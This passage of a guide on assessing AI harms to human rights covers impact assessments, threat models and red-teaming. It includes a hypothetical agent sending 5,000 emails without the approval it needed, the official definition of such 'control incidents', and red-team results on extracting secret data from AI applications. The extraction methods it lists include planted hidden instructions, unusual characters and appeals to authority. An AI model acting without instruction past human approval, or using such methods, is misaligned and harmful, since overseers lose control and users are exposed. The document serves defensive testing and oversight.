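If the work continues, the team can consult the people whom the system may affect. It identifies those most at risk, considers which viewpoints it lacks, and chooses a safe way to hear them. Consultation is optional under HUDERIA, but the Guiding Principles call for it whenever a company assesses its effects on rights. When the risk is repression, consultation can endanger the people who take part. For example, officials could use a list of protest organisers who attended a meeting against them. Where direct consultation isn't possible, the United Nations suggests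 consulting independent experts, including human rights defenders. The Council of Europe had not yet written its detailed materials on consultation when it published the 2026 edition.

The full assessment examines how each harm could happen and scores it again. Team members also ask whether the system would do more damage when combined with other systems. Summaries of posts may seem fairly harmless alone, but could lead to many more arrests if the police also have facial recognition cameras.

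Finally, the team writes a plan, choosing from four kinds of measure in order of preference:

1. Avoid the harm, for instance by not using the system for demonstrations.
2. Mitigate it, by removing names and deleting the summaries after the event.
3. Restore the people affected, by releasing the organiser and clearing her police record.
4. Compensate them where nothing better is possible.

An organiser can't seek a remedy if she never learns that a summary led to her arrest, so the plan should say what the police will tell her and when. The city should review the assessment whenever the system, its use or the law changes. Complaints are useful, but the United Nations warns that a fall in their number may mean that people have lost trust in the complaints procedure. People who fear the police also have a reason not to complain to them.

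### The EU's compulsory assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Under the EU Code, by contrast, it is model developers who should consider fundamental rights. The Article 27 requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

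Before first using the system, the deployer has to describe:

- how, for how long and how often it will use the system;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what harm they may suffer;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

It must update this information when it becomes outdated, and the European Union also requires it to send the results to the national market surveillance authority on a standard form. It does not need the authority's approval.

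Cuatrecasas explains that the EU has postponed the start of the duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The EU attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national supervision. Until the duty applies, public bodies can do the assessment voluntarily. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, offers public authorities a five-phase procedure.

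The law does not cover systems that states use exclusively for national security, so an intelligence agency that spies on dissidents may never have to assess those systems. A provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk because it performs only a "preparatory task". FRA wants regulators to interpret this exemption narrowly, since preparatory work such as sorting information can still influence a decision. The exemption excludes systems that profile individuals, but a provider might argue that a tool that only summarises posts does not profile anyone.

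Deployers may refer to an existing data protection assessment. EDRi also fears that they will use this as a shortcut and assess only data protection. The city's data protection officer might confirm that the police store posts securely and delete them on time, without considering whether residents have become afraid to demonstrate.

### Evidence from practice

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) has the best evidence on how organisations assess these risks in practice. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, its researchers interviewed developers, deployers and experts about AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. None of the developers or deployers of potentially high-risk systems assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly examined data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. People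 who worked with the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk.

These interviews took place before the EU's assessment duty applied and before an official form existed, so they provide a baseline but can't show whether compulsory assessments will fail. Several interviewees expected the AI Act to help them build better systems.

There is less evidence on HUDERIA. While it was still a proposal, two civil society groups, ECNL and Data & Society, warned that the Council of Europe would need to do a great deal of work to develop and test it. The Council launched a training academy and an online platform in June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA Methodology for risk and impact assessment*. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Introduces HUDERIA for AI Risk and Impact Assessments* reports that the Council also planned pilot projects to improve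 the method. Pilots can show whether officials understand the questions, but they are less likely to show whether the method restrains a repressive authority, because such an authority is unlikely to volunteer for one.

Companies have had few public examples of human rights assessments to follow. BSR, a business advisory organisation, tried to fill that gap with *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain*, which covers everyone from suppliers to users and proposes both precautions and remedies. A developer can learn from an industry-wide study that police may misuse its model, but someone still has to examine the particular police force that would use it.

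Remedies for these abuses are even less developed. The legal scholar Yuval Shany writes that people expected international human rights bodies to find effective ways to hold technology companies to account, and that these expectations "remain largely unmet". An assessment may therefore correctly identify a victim who has no effective way to seek redress.

A simple way to check any organisation's assessments is to count the systems it changed or abandoned because of them. If a ministry has assessed 30 systems and changed or abandoned none, its staff probably did the assessments after the ministry had already decided to buy the systems, though all 30 may have been harmless.

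### The objection that rights are too broad to measure

Testers can count how often a model states a wrong date, but they have no unit for measuring harm to freedom of assembly. d.pia.lab (2025), a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told the European Commission that the concept of "risk to fundamental rights" remains unclear, even though the AI Act's risk management rules depend on it. If specialists can't say when such a risk exists, two companies may assess the same system in good faith and reach opposite conclusions.

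Supporters of a rights-based approach reply that states have already agreed on human rights norms, and that engineers, officials and campaigners can use rights as a shared vocabulary. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* makes this argument. The argument is more convincing for planning assessments than for scoring them, because assessors can use a right to decide which tests to run and whom to consult.

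To assess the effect on freedom of assembly, the city could test the model on 100 pairs of posts announcing a demonstration. The posts in each pair are identical except that one comes from the mayor's critics and the other from her supporters. If the model labels 30 of the critics' posts as threats and only 10 of the supporters', the city has found a measurable bias. For privacy, the city could test whether the model tries to identify who wrote anonymous posts, using posts by invented people. For the right to a fair hearing, it could ask defence lawyers whether they could discover that a summary had influenced an arrest, and what they would need to challenge it.

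The city can't combine these results into a human rights score. Even if the model passed the paired-post test perfectly, the police could still use its summaries to detain organisers from both sides.

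## Writing a threat model for a category of harm

Testing a model can't show whether the police will misuse its summaries, so the threat model has to describe what they might do with them.

### The parts of a threat model

A complete threat model has eight parts:

1. Source of harm: the person, fault or AI agent that starts the chain of events.
2. Motive: what the person wants, and what they would settle for.
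3. Resources and skill: their money, time, helpers and expertise.
4. Access: what they can reach, such as a public website, a paid account or the model's own files.
5. Steps from access to harm: everything that has to happen, in order, including what happens outside the AI system.
6. Victims: everyone who gets hurt, including people who never use the system.
7. Existing safeguards: what stands in the way at each step, and the evidence that it works.
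8. Success: the observable result that would count as the harm, or the nearest result that testers can safely and lawfully produce.

The early entries in a threat model limit the later ones. Someone who wants to frighten one poll worker needs far less money and access than someone who wants to change the result of a state election, and will follow different steps. A harm category therefore usually needs several threat models. The steps have to continue beyond the AI system, because a threatening message can only frighten the poll worker after someone sends it.

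### Three sources of harm

In the example of the county election office's chatbot, one source of harm was malicious (the campaign worker with the false notice) and the other was an ordinary failure (the old leaflet).

An AI agent can also cause harm by doing something nobody told it to do. Suppose the county replaces the chatbot with an agent that drafts emails to voters, and a clerk has to approve each email before it goes out. One night the agent sends 5,000 emails without approval.

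*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), joint guidance from NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, calls such an event an "SI control incident". It occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These policies, controls or measures can be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to define the agent's task or keep people in charge of it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action.

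The county should therefore classify the 5,000 emails by their cause. If the campaign worker had planted a hidden order to send the emails in a web page that the agent read, NIST, NSA and CISA would count the action as instructed, and the primary cause would be an attack. If a clerk had approved the emails without noticing a wrong date in them, the incident would be an ordinary failure. If the agent had queued the emails and a clerk had stopped them in time, it would be a near-miss.

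The agencies also distinguish control incidents, where the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system or its data is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without instruction. An agent that makes unauthorised payments or contacts outsiders without attacking any computer causes only a control incident.

A control incident might not hurt anyone, for example if all 5,000 emails give the right date. The definition is about whether people kept control, so a threat model for a social harm still has to specify who would suffer and how. The word "significant" also leaves room for disagreement, and the agencies list severity scores as future work.

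Four of the eight parts need different entries when there is no malicious person:

| Part | Malicious person | Ordinary failure | Agent acting without instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | What the person wants | None; record the pressures that keep the fault in place, such as a backlog | The goal that the operator assigned, and what counts as completing it |
| Resources and skill | Money, time and expertise | How many people the fault reaches, and whether staff could notice it | The agent's abilities, tools and running time |
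| Access | Accounts, files and data within reach | The point where the system's output enters a decision | The agent's permissions, including any that the operator granted by mistake |
| Success | The person gets a usable result | An error costs somebody something | The agent crosses a limit, with or without a victim |

### NIST's draft guidance on misuse

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) covers only misuse by malicious people. The guide is voluntary, and the January 2025 version is a second draft, written after public comments on the first. It is mainly for the companies that first develop the large models that Biden's order called dual-use foundation models.

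The guide covers deliberate misuse that endangers public safety, which it uses broadly to mean security, the economy, and public health and safety. It includes possible future harms, such as help with a biological weapon, and current ones, such as sexual images of children and intimate images of real people who did not consent. It considers only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. It excludes accidents and smaller specialised models.

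Its seven objectives follow a model's life cycle. A developer should identify how people might misuse the model, plan how to manage that risk, protect the model from theft, measure the risk of misuse, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and publish an account of these steps.

Threat modelling belongs to the first objective and starts before training, when the developer must guess the new model's abilities from similar models already in use. The developer then writes a list of "threat profiles". Each profile names the people who might misuse the model, the harmful task they might accomplish, how they would use the model for it, and how the task would lead to harm. One ability can need several profiles. For example, criminals and governments might both use a model to find weaknesses in software, but for different purposes.

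For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. NIST leaves motives, rival tools and existing safeguards to this stage. Together, the profile and the estimate cover most of the eight parts, but neither has a separate entry for victims.

Two appendices apply the method to particular dangers. The appendix on chemical and biological misuse separates governments from other actors and suggests three profiles for non-government actors: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Developers compare these actors by their scientific skill, time, access to materials and ability to use AI models. They then ask which barriers a model could lower. A barrier can be technical (such as missing laboratory know-how), operational (such as missing equipment) or motivational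 (such as the belief that the project is too difficult). To decide which scenarios to study in detail, developers consider how severe the harm would be, how much the model adds, and how likely it is to help someone past a barrier.

The appendix on cyber misuse groups attackers by motive and sophistication. It describes three ways in which a model could increase attacks:

- automation: the same attacker makes more attempts;
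- attainment: more of the attempts succeed;
- accessibility: more people become able to try.

NIST gives an example of how to estimate the risk added by automation. If a model takes over a task that uses 20% of an attacker's time, the attacker can carry out 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times as many attacks in the same hours, so the added risk is 25% of the existing risk. NIST warns that the true increase could be smaller, because the extra targets may be harder to attack, or larger, because attacks that take less time may attract more people.

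All three ideas are useful for analyzing the attack on the county board candidate. One person could write 300 posts (automation), the pictures were convincing (attainment), and making them took no skill in photo editing (accessibility). The formula is less useful. If AI did 80% of the work, the formula would give five times as many attacks, but a former partner with a grudge against one woman would more likely spend the saved time on more posts about her than on attacking other people.

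The guide has no appendix on elections, gender-based violence or human rights, so developers who want to test for these harms have to build their own threat profiles. It also excludes smaller models, though an app that undresses people in photographs may run on one. The suggested profiles rank actors by expertise, but someone who abuses a former partner may have no expertise and still know where she lives and what would humiliate her. For chemical and biological risks, NIST expects US government agencies to supply information about likely attackers, which would not work for repression because the government may be the attacker.

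### How NIST's taxonomy sorts attackers

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) gives testers a more exact vocabulary for two of the eight parts, access and skill. The current edition sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Attackers' goals differ by what they want to damage. An attack on availability makes the system slow or unusable for others. An attack on integrity makes the system produce results that serve the attacker, and an attack on privacy extracts information it should not reveal. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, where the attacker gets around the developer's restrictions on harmful uses.

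Capabilities are what the attacker controls. For systems that make predictions, such as spam filters, these include the training data and its labels, the model, its source code and its inputs. An attacker with the least control can only send queries and read the answers.

Attacks range from "white-box", in which the attacker knows everything about the system, to "black-box", in which the attacker knows little or nothing about its inner workings. In a "grey-box" attack, which lies between the two, the attacker might know a model's design but not its training data.

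The campaign worker who plants a false notice attacks the integrity of the county's chatbot. He has black-box knowledge and controls one page that the chatbot reads. Testers who have this description know not to give themselves the chatbot's source code.

The draft successor, SP 2400-102 (November 2026), sorts attackers in the same way. It focuses on attacks against AI agents and includes a new index for them. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December. An agent that can send emails or spend money gives an attacker more ways to cause harm than a chatbot that only answers questions, so the added detail should help anyone writing a threat model for the county's email agent.

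The taxonomy is hard to apply to social harms mainly because it describes attacks on AI systems, and the man who targeted the candidate may not have attacked one. If the image app undressed people whenever a customer asked, he used it as its makers intended and bypassed no restriction, so his conduct would be hard to place in the taxonomy. The 2025 edition also excludes failures that happen without an attacker, such as inaccuracy, so it leaves out the old leaflet and most discrimination. It does not classify attacks by victim.

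### A threat model for the candidate's case

Suppose the developer of a chatbot that can edit pictures reads about the attack on the candidate and wants to know whether one person could do the same with its product. Nobody found out who attacked her, so the developer keeps all three suspects in the threat model. The figures for time and money are assumptions, which the developer should replace when it has evidence from real cases.

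| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source of harm | One adult acting on purpose: a rival's supporter, a former partner or a county official |
| Motive | To make her lose, to punish her, or to stop her questions about a contract |
| Resources and skill | Two weeks of evenings, less than $100 and ordinary computer skills. The former partner also knows her habits, and the official may be able to look up records about her |
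| Access | A normal paid account, black-box knowledge, the portraits on her campaign website, and social media accounts that anyone can open |
| Steps | The person copies her portraits, obtains a sexual picture and several hundred abusive posts from the system, and publishes them under invented names. Residents see them, and she gives up public events |
| Victims | The candidate and her family, voters who can no longer question her, and other women who decide not to stand |
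| Existing safeguards | The system's refusals and picture filter, the developer's monitoring of accounts, the social media platforms' rules on fake accounts and intimate images, and criminal law. The developer records the evidence for each, or writes "untested" |
| Success | In reality, she gives up at least one public event because of the material. In a test, someone with the same limits obtains a recognisable sexual picture of a consenting volunteer and 50 usable abusive posts about an invented candidate |

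The threat model needs two definitions of success because no tester can ethically try to drive a woman out of an election. The definition used in testing stops at the last step before anyone gets hurt. It requires both the picture and the posts, since the developer wants to know whether one product could supply the whole campaign. The developer should still record each result separately, because the picture alone would do serious harm.

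Which safeguards matter depends on the suspect. The rival's supporter has a deadline, so a safeguard that delays him by a month stops him. That delay matters little to a former partner, who might also settle for sending one picture to her employer instead of making the 300 posts. The official risks his job, so he may give up if the developer requires proof of identity. If these differences would change the test, the developer should split the threat model into three.

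### Breaking the risk into a chain

The steps can also serve as a chain of conditional probabilities, in which each link is the chance that one event happens given that all the earlier ones have happened. For a single candidate in a single campaign:

chance of harm = P(attempt) × P(material, given an attempt) × P(exposure, given the material) × P(withdrawal, given exposure)

"Withdrawal" here means that she gives up at least one public event. All the numbers below are invented to show the method.

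| Link | Illustrative probability | Where better evidence could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tries to use the system against her in this way | 2% | Surveys of candidates, police reports, the developer's records |
| The system supplies usable material | 60% | A red team |
| Residents see the material | 50% | Social media platforms |
| She gives up at least one public event | 40% | Interviews with candidates |

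The result is 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.0024, or 24 in every 10,000 candidates. A different harm needs a different chain. The pictures humiliate her as soon as residents see them, even if she cancels nothing, so the developer would leave out the last link for that harm and get 60 in 10,000.

A red team can measure only the second link. Its members can play the attacker, but they can't learn from the system how many people hold such grudges, how quickly a platform would remove the posts, or how a frightened candidate would react.

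Even this link needs care, because its probability is per attacker, not per request. Suppose the system supplies usable material in 10% of requests. If attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of getting it at least once. A developer who used 10% for this link would be assuming that every attacker tries only once.

The total is very uncertain. The red team can't measure three of the links, and if each could be anywhere from half to double its figure in the table, the total could be anywhere from 3 to 192 in 10,000. More red-teaming would not narrow that range.

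Comparisons are more reliable. Suppose new safeguards reduce the second link from 60% to 10%. The harm passing through this system falls to a sixth, from 24 to 4 in 10,000. It would fall by the same proportion whatever the other three figures were, provided the safeguards don't change them. The developer can therefore learn from a red team that one version of its product is safer than another without knowing how dangerous either is.

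The benefit to candidates is probably smaller, because some of the people the system refuses will use another tool. If half of them got equally good material elsewhere, the safeguards would prevent 10 cases in 10,000 instead of 20. This is the marginal risk that NIST asks developers to estimate. Testers can study it more directly with an uplift study, which compares people who have the AI system with people who have only other tools.

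### Discrimination without an attacker

A threat model for discrimination has the same parts, except that it has no attacker. For example, the city benefits office that uses a language model to sort applications might also use it to summarise the medical evidence for a clerk.

- Source: the model leaves out important evidence more often when the medical file is long, and disabled applicants tend to have longer files.
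- Motive: nobody wants this result, but the office has a backlog and rewards clerks for speed.
- Resources and skill: the clerks have ten minutes per case and no medical training.
- Access: the summary is the first thing a clerk reads, and often the only one.
- Steps: the model omits the evidence, the clerk doesn't notice, the office rejects an eligible person, and no appeal corrects the mistake.
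- Victims: disabled applicants and the people who depend on their income.
- Safeguards: the clerk's check and the right to appeal.
- Success, which here means a failure of the system: the office wrongly rejects eligible disabled applicants more often than other eligible applicants.

This chain has no link for an attempt, because every application passes through the model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model omits important evidence from 8% of eligible disabled applicants' files and 2% of other eligible applicants' files. Clerks miss half of these omissions, and 70% of the resulting rejections stand. The office then wrongly turns away 28 in every 1,000 eligible disabled applicants (0.08 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 2.8%) and 7 in every 1,000 other eligible applicants.

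An equally small flaw in the candidate's case would do less damage because few people would try to exploit it, whereas the flaw in the benefits office does harm without anyone exploiting it. Testers can measure the model's omissions by giving it files whose contents they know, and can measure how clerks respond to faulty summaries by asking them to decide prepared cases. The 70% figure has to come from appeal records, and it may be higher for disabled applicants if illness makes it harder for them to appeal.

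### Common failures

Many supposed threat models are only harm categories. The statement "Bad actors could use AI to harass women in politics" is true, but it doesn't specify what testers should try or when they should stop. A quick check is to have two teams separately design a test from the same text. If one team tests fake pictures and the other tests whether the chatbot insults senators, the text still describes only a category.

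Another mistake is to assume that the attacker has unlimited ability. A "determined adversary" with endless time, money and skill will defeat any safeguard, so the test result is known in advance. The developer may then spend its budget on defences against a foreign intelligence service while anyone with a free account can still generate nude images of a neighbour. Vassilev and colleagues see a use for white-box attacks, which show how a system performs in the worst case. Testers can include one as long as they label it as the worst case, not the likely one. NIST recommends comparing the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a realistic attacker. This also helps testers avoid assuming too weak an attacker, because a red team that stops after an hour can't represent someone who has two weeks.

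Developers also tend to assume that their safeguards work. NIST says safeguards against misuse are often brittle, because a model that refuses a harmful request may comply when someone rewords it. NIST tells developers to gather evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it.

The assumption is especially misleading when there are several safeguards. Suppose the model fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests, and the picture filter misses 10% of harmful pictures. Multiplying the two rates gives 1%, but this is the share that gets through only if the failures are unrelated. If the pictures that get past the model are the same ones that the filter can't recognise, up to 10% get through. The chain should therefore use the filter's failure rate for pictures that get past the model, which testers can find only by testing the two safeguards together.

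Safeguards can also weaken over time as people learn how to avoid them. NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety for this when deciding whether to release a model. NIST (2026) also announced a mathematical proof, extending the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. A threat model should therefore date the evidence for each safeguard.

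Finally, threat models often leave out the victims, particularly when security specialists write them. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is only partly fair, because in the October guidance NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to coordinate with affected parties and set up a channel for outside reports. But a voter who received a wrong date by email can't use that channel unless she knows that an agent sent the email and which company to contact.

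Leaving out victims also leads to the wrong tests. The developer in the candidate's case built its threat model around a picture and a set of posts, because its product makes those. Women who have stood for local office might say they feared the threats to visit their homes more than the pictures. The developer would then have to add a step in which the attacker looks for the candidate's address, and test whether its product helps him find it.

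## Planning and running a red-team exercise

A red team can take its question from the threat model. In the candidate's case, the developer of the picture-editing chatbot wants to know whether one person with the attacker's time, money and skills can get both the sexual picture of a consenting volunteer and the 50 abusive posts about an invented candidate. Testers can answer yes or no and report how often they succeeded and how long it took.

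### Legal duties and official guidance

Red-teaming is voluntary for most organisations. The main exception is *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025. It requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised, up-to-date methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce those risks. The article does not set a minimum number of attempts, require outside testers or require developers to publish the tests they document. It places no duty on a county that only rents a chatbot.

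Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that companies that signed the EU Code must have qualified, independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. A company is exempt if the model is already proven to be comparably safe, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception will be hard for outsiders to check, because only the company knows whom it asked and what terms it offered.

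The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, gives the most practical official advice. It divides the work into 15 steps, with five each for planning, attacking, and reporting and repair. The institute revised its 2024 edition after red-teaming a system that, much like the county's chatbot, looks up documents before it answers. However, the guide defines red-teaming from an attacker's point of view. A county that followed it closely might plant false notices but never ask the ordinary question that would reveal that the chatbot is using last year's leaflet.

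An international standard for red-teaming AI systems is still at an early stage. The standards bodies ISO and IEC began work on a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, in April 2025. According to Serbia's standards institute, it will cover terminology, risks, and methods for planning and running tests. DIN, the German standards institute, listed it as an approved work item in August 2026, so a company that claimed at that time to follow an ISO standard for red-teaming could not have meant this one. ISO is also drafting a related part on assessing systems that generate text, which includes red-teaming as one of the methods.

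### Choosing what to test

The developer can test a model by itself, the system built around it, or the deployment that people use. Testing the model by itself is efficient because many products may depend on it, and testers can find a weakness before anyone builds on it. But the picture filter in the candidate's case is outside the model. Testing only the model would overstate the danger if the filter works and would not show whether it does, so the developer should test the whole product.

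A county should test its own deployment, since that is where the leaflet is, and it will probably have to write its own questions. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports on a Singapore pilot in which organisations tested AI applications already in use. They rarely used ready-made test sets, except to check for unsafe content in applications that outsiders could reach. Most often they wrote tests for their own use case, and many added red-teaming for unusual situations.

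The EU's rules are less helpful here because the safety chapter of the EU Code applies to model developers, not to AI systems. A developer could keep its promises under the chapter while a customer's badly designed product still harmed people.

Testers can try dangerous requests in a private copy of the product without affecting customers. Testing the live product shows how its parts work together, including any feature that publishes results automatically, but a successful test there could expose a real person. For the candidate's case, the developer should make the pictures in a private copy and use the live product only for harmless checks.

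### Settling access

A tester with an ordinary account sees the product as the attacker in the threat model would, so the results are realistic. With more access, testers can find weaknesses faster and learn what the model could do if someone later got past its safeguards. The developer can get both benefits by running two rounds. In the first, testers have only the attacker's access. In the second, they also receive the filter's rules and a version of the model with fewer safeguards. The developer should report the rounds separately.

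Under the EU Code, companies should give outside evaluators adequate access. The Future of Life Institute's examples of such access include a model's internal calculations, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. It also warns that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time, which makes their conclusions less reliable. The contract should therefore state the number of working days, the model versions and the documents that testers will receive.

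Planners also need to decide whether to leave the company's own monitoring on during the exercise. The preparations in Japan AISI's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Summary* (2025) include warning staff about the exercise and, where needed, asking them to switch off monitoring or ignore alerts. This prevents a false alarm but also removes one of the safeguards in the threat model. A developer that wants to know whether its staff would notice an abusive account should leave monitoring on for part of the test and tell only a few managers about it.

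### Expert, public and automated testing

| | Experts | The public | Automated tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they find best | Subtle or specialised harms, and attacks that need patience | Unexpected failures across many subjects | Rare failures, and old failures that return after an update |
| Main cost | Fees and scarce time | Organising the event and checking thousands of reports | Building the tests and checking the automated judge |
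| Who or what they miss | People outside the experts' own circle | People without time, internet access or confidence | Harms that nobody thought to put into the program |

The largest early public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. The White House post *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) called it the first public red-teaming event for AI companies' language models. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested eight models in more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, according to the organisers' findings in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the developers that supplied models.

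*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that each contestant had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, which is less than two and a half minutes per task for anyone who tried them all. An attacker who spends three hours an evening for two weeks has 42 hours, about 50 times as long. The event was therefore good at finding failures that take little time to produce in many areas, but it couldn't show what a persistent attacker would achieve.

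A hacker convention also attracts a particular kind of participant. The organisers tried to widen the group by inviting people who usually have no part in early testing, including 120 community college students, according to Business Wire's *Generative Red Team Challenge Opens Next Friday at DEF CON 31*. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes a later challenge in which AI Village asked contestants for major flaws in a model instead of single failures. Major flaws are more useful to a developer because a single picture that gets past a filter may be an accident, while a filter that fails on every group photograph has a fault the developer can repair.

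Singapore's first exercise, in late 2024, used both invited experts and a larger online group. Its organiser was the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, working with Humane Intelligence. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) gives these results:

| | Invited experts | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54 from nine countries | 308 from seven countries |
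| Time available | Half a day | 12 days, at times of their choice |
| Answers they flagged as biased | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Flags that reviewers upheld | 1,335 (60%) | 1,887 (61%) |
| Upheld flags per person | About 25 | About 6 |

Reviewers upheld almost the same share of flags from the experts and the online participants, so the two groups' reports were about equally reliable. The experts produced four times as many upheld flags per person, perhaps because they had travelled to Singapore for the exercise, while an online participant could log in once and leave. The share of flags upheld is not an attack success rate, because it doesn't count the answers that nobody flagged.

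*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) looks at NIST's ARIA pilot, the Singapore exercise and a public exercise at a 2024 security conference, and argues that public red-teaming can produce meaningful results and spread to many countries. But for a narrow question like the one about the candidate, it's better to start with a small expert team. Automated tools can then repeat the team's successful methods thousands of times, and participants in a public exercise can look for harms the experts missed.

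The expert team should include people who understand the harm as well as software experts. For the candidate's case, it could include a security tester, a specialist in online abuse, a campaign worker and a woman who has stood for local office. Japan AISI gives the example of doctors, nurses and medical lawyers for a healthcare system. It also says that whoever plans the attacks must be independent of the manager responsible for the product. Otherwise, the person who decides how hard to test may have a release date that depends on the result.

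### Languages and local knowledge

Specialists in linguistics, sociology and culture made up much of Singapore's 2024 expert group. Before the test, each country's group chose the three kinds of bias it considered most important. The Indian group put caste first. Vietnamese participants raised bias against young people, since their society gives older people more respect. A team that had only translated an American list would have missed caste and might have tested for bias against older people instead of younger people.

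Local knowledge also matters for judging a model's answers. In one test, a model wrote a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners and gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk man an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one. The testers recognised the stereotypes, which a reader unfamiliar with Singapore might have missed.

IMDA repeated the exercise in January 2026, this time to test whether people could get AI applications to reveal confidential data. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) is unusually informative for a recent exercise because it describes the design, gives the number of attempts and compares languages. More than 80 testers from 14 countries had three hours to attack first-language and English versions of seven simulated applications. Each application held a secret code, and a tester succeeded only by finding and submitting it, so nobody had to debate whether an answer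 was harmful.

Every tester found at least one code in English and one in a regional language, but only six found all the codes. The figures below are the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Method of attack | English | Regional languages (average of countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording whose purpose the application failed to recognise | 48% | 59% |
| Unusual characters or data formats | 22% | 53% |
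| Appeals to authority, manners or custom | 38% | 26% |
| A request hidden inside another task | 46% | 47% |

The biggest difference was in attacks with unusual characters or formats, which succeeded more than twice as often in regional languages. Appeals to authority and custom, however, worked better in English. IMDA writes that the English applications could effectively identify the purpose behind different wordings, but 48% of attacks that used such wordings succeeded.

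IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an early summary, gives a more dramatic example, in which one participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get the data in English but succeeded immediately in Khmer. This is one person's experience with one application, so the table is better evidence. Vietnamese testers also found that methods that worked quickly in their own language were less effective against applications in other languages, such as Malay. A developer therefore can't assume that test results in one regional language will hold for the others.

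For the county's chatbot, fluent Spanish speakers should write questions as local voters would ask them, including any mixture of Spanish and English. Translating a list of English questions would be cheaper and would make the Spanish and English sets easier to compare. The county can do both if it keeps the results separate.

### Harm definitions and scoring rules

Most tests for social harms have no secret code to show whether they succeeded, so the team has to write rules for judging success. A post about the invented candidate could count as usable if a stranger could publish it without rewriting it and it threatens her, sexualises her or makes a humiliating false claim about her. Harsh criticism of her policies would not count. A picture could count as recognisable if three people who have seen the volunteer's photograph can each pick her out from ten faces.

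NIST tried a simpler approach in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. Its three scenarios used harmless subjects as substitutes for serious risks:

- Testers tried to make an application reveal the endings of television programmes, which stood in for private or dangerous information.
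- They tried to get recipes that broke a user's dietary requirements, which stood in for risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias.
- They tried to get false travel information, which stood in for any false claim that an application makes confidently.

The applications could fail by releasing content they should withhold or by refusing acceptable requests. The second rule is a useful check for over-blocking, such as a chatbot's refusal to make an ordinary campaign poster. The substitutes are less convincing because an application may have had different training on television spoilers than on intimate pictures, so its success at withholding spoilers is weak evidence that it would handle intimate pictures safely.

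Even these simple scenarios were hard to judge. NIST (2025) reports that its annotators assessed 508 dialogues. In their first, uncalibrated judgements on whether an application had broken its rules, they answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times, so they were unsure in 15% of the 741 judgements. A team that allows only "harmful" and "not harmful" as answers will hide such doubts. Annotators in Singapore's 2024 exercise had only those two options, and some would have preferred a sliding scale.

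NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three testing methods with different purposes: fixed questions confirm what an application can do, red-teaming puts it under stress, and field testing shows how people use it normally. The pilot's example scores run from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk.

| Application | Fixed questions | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
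| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

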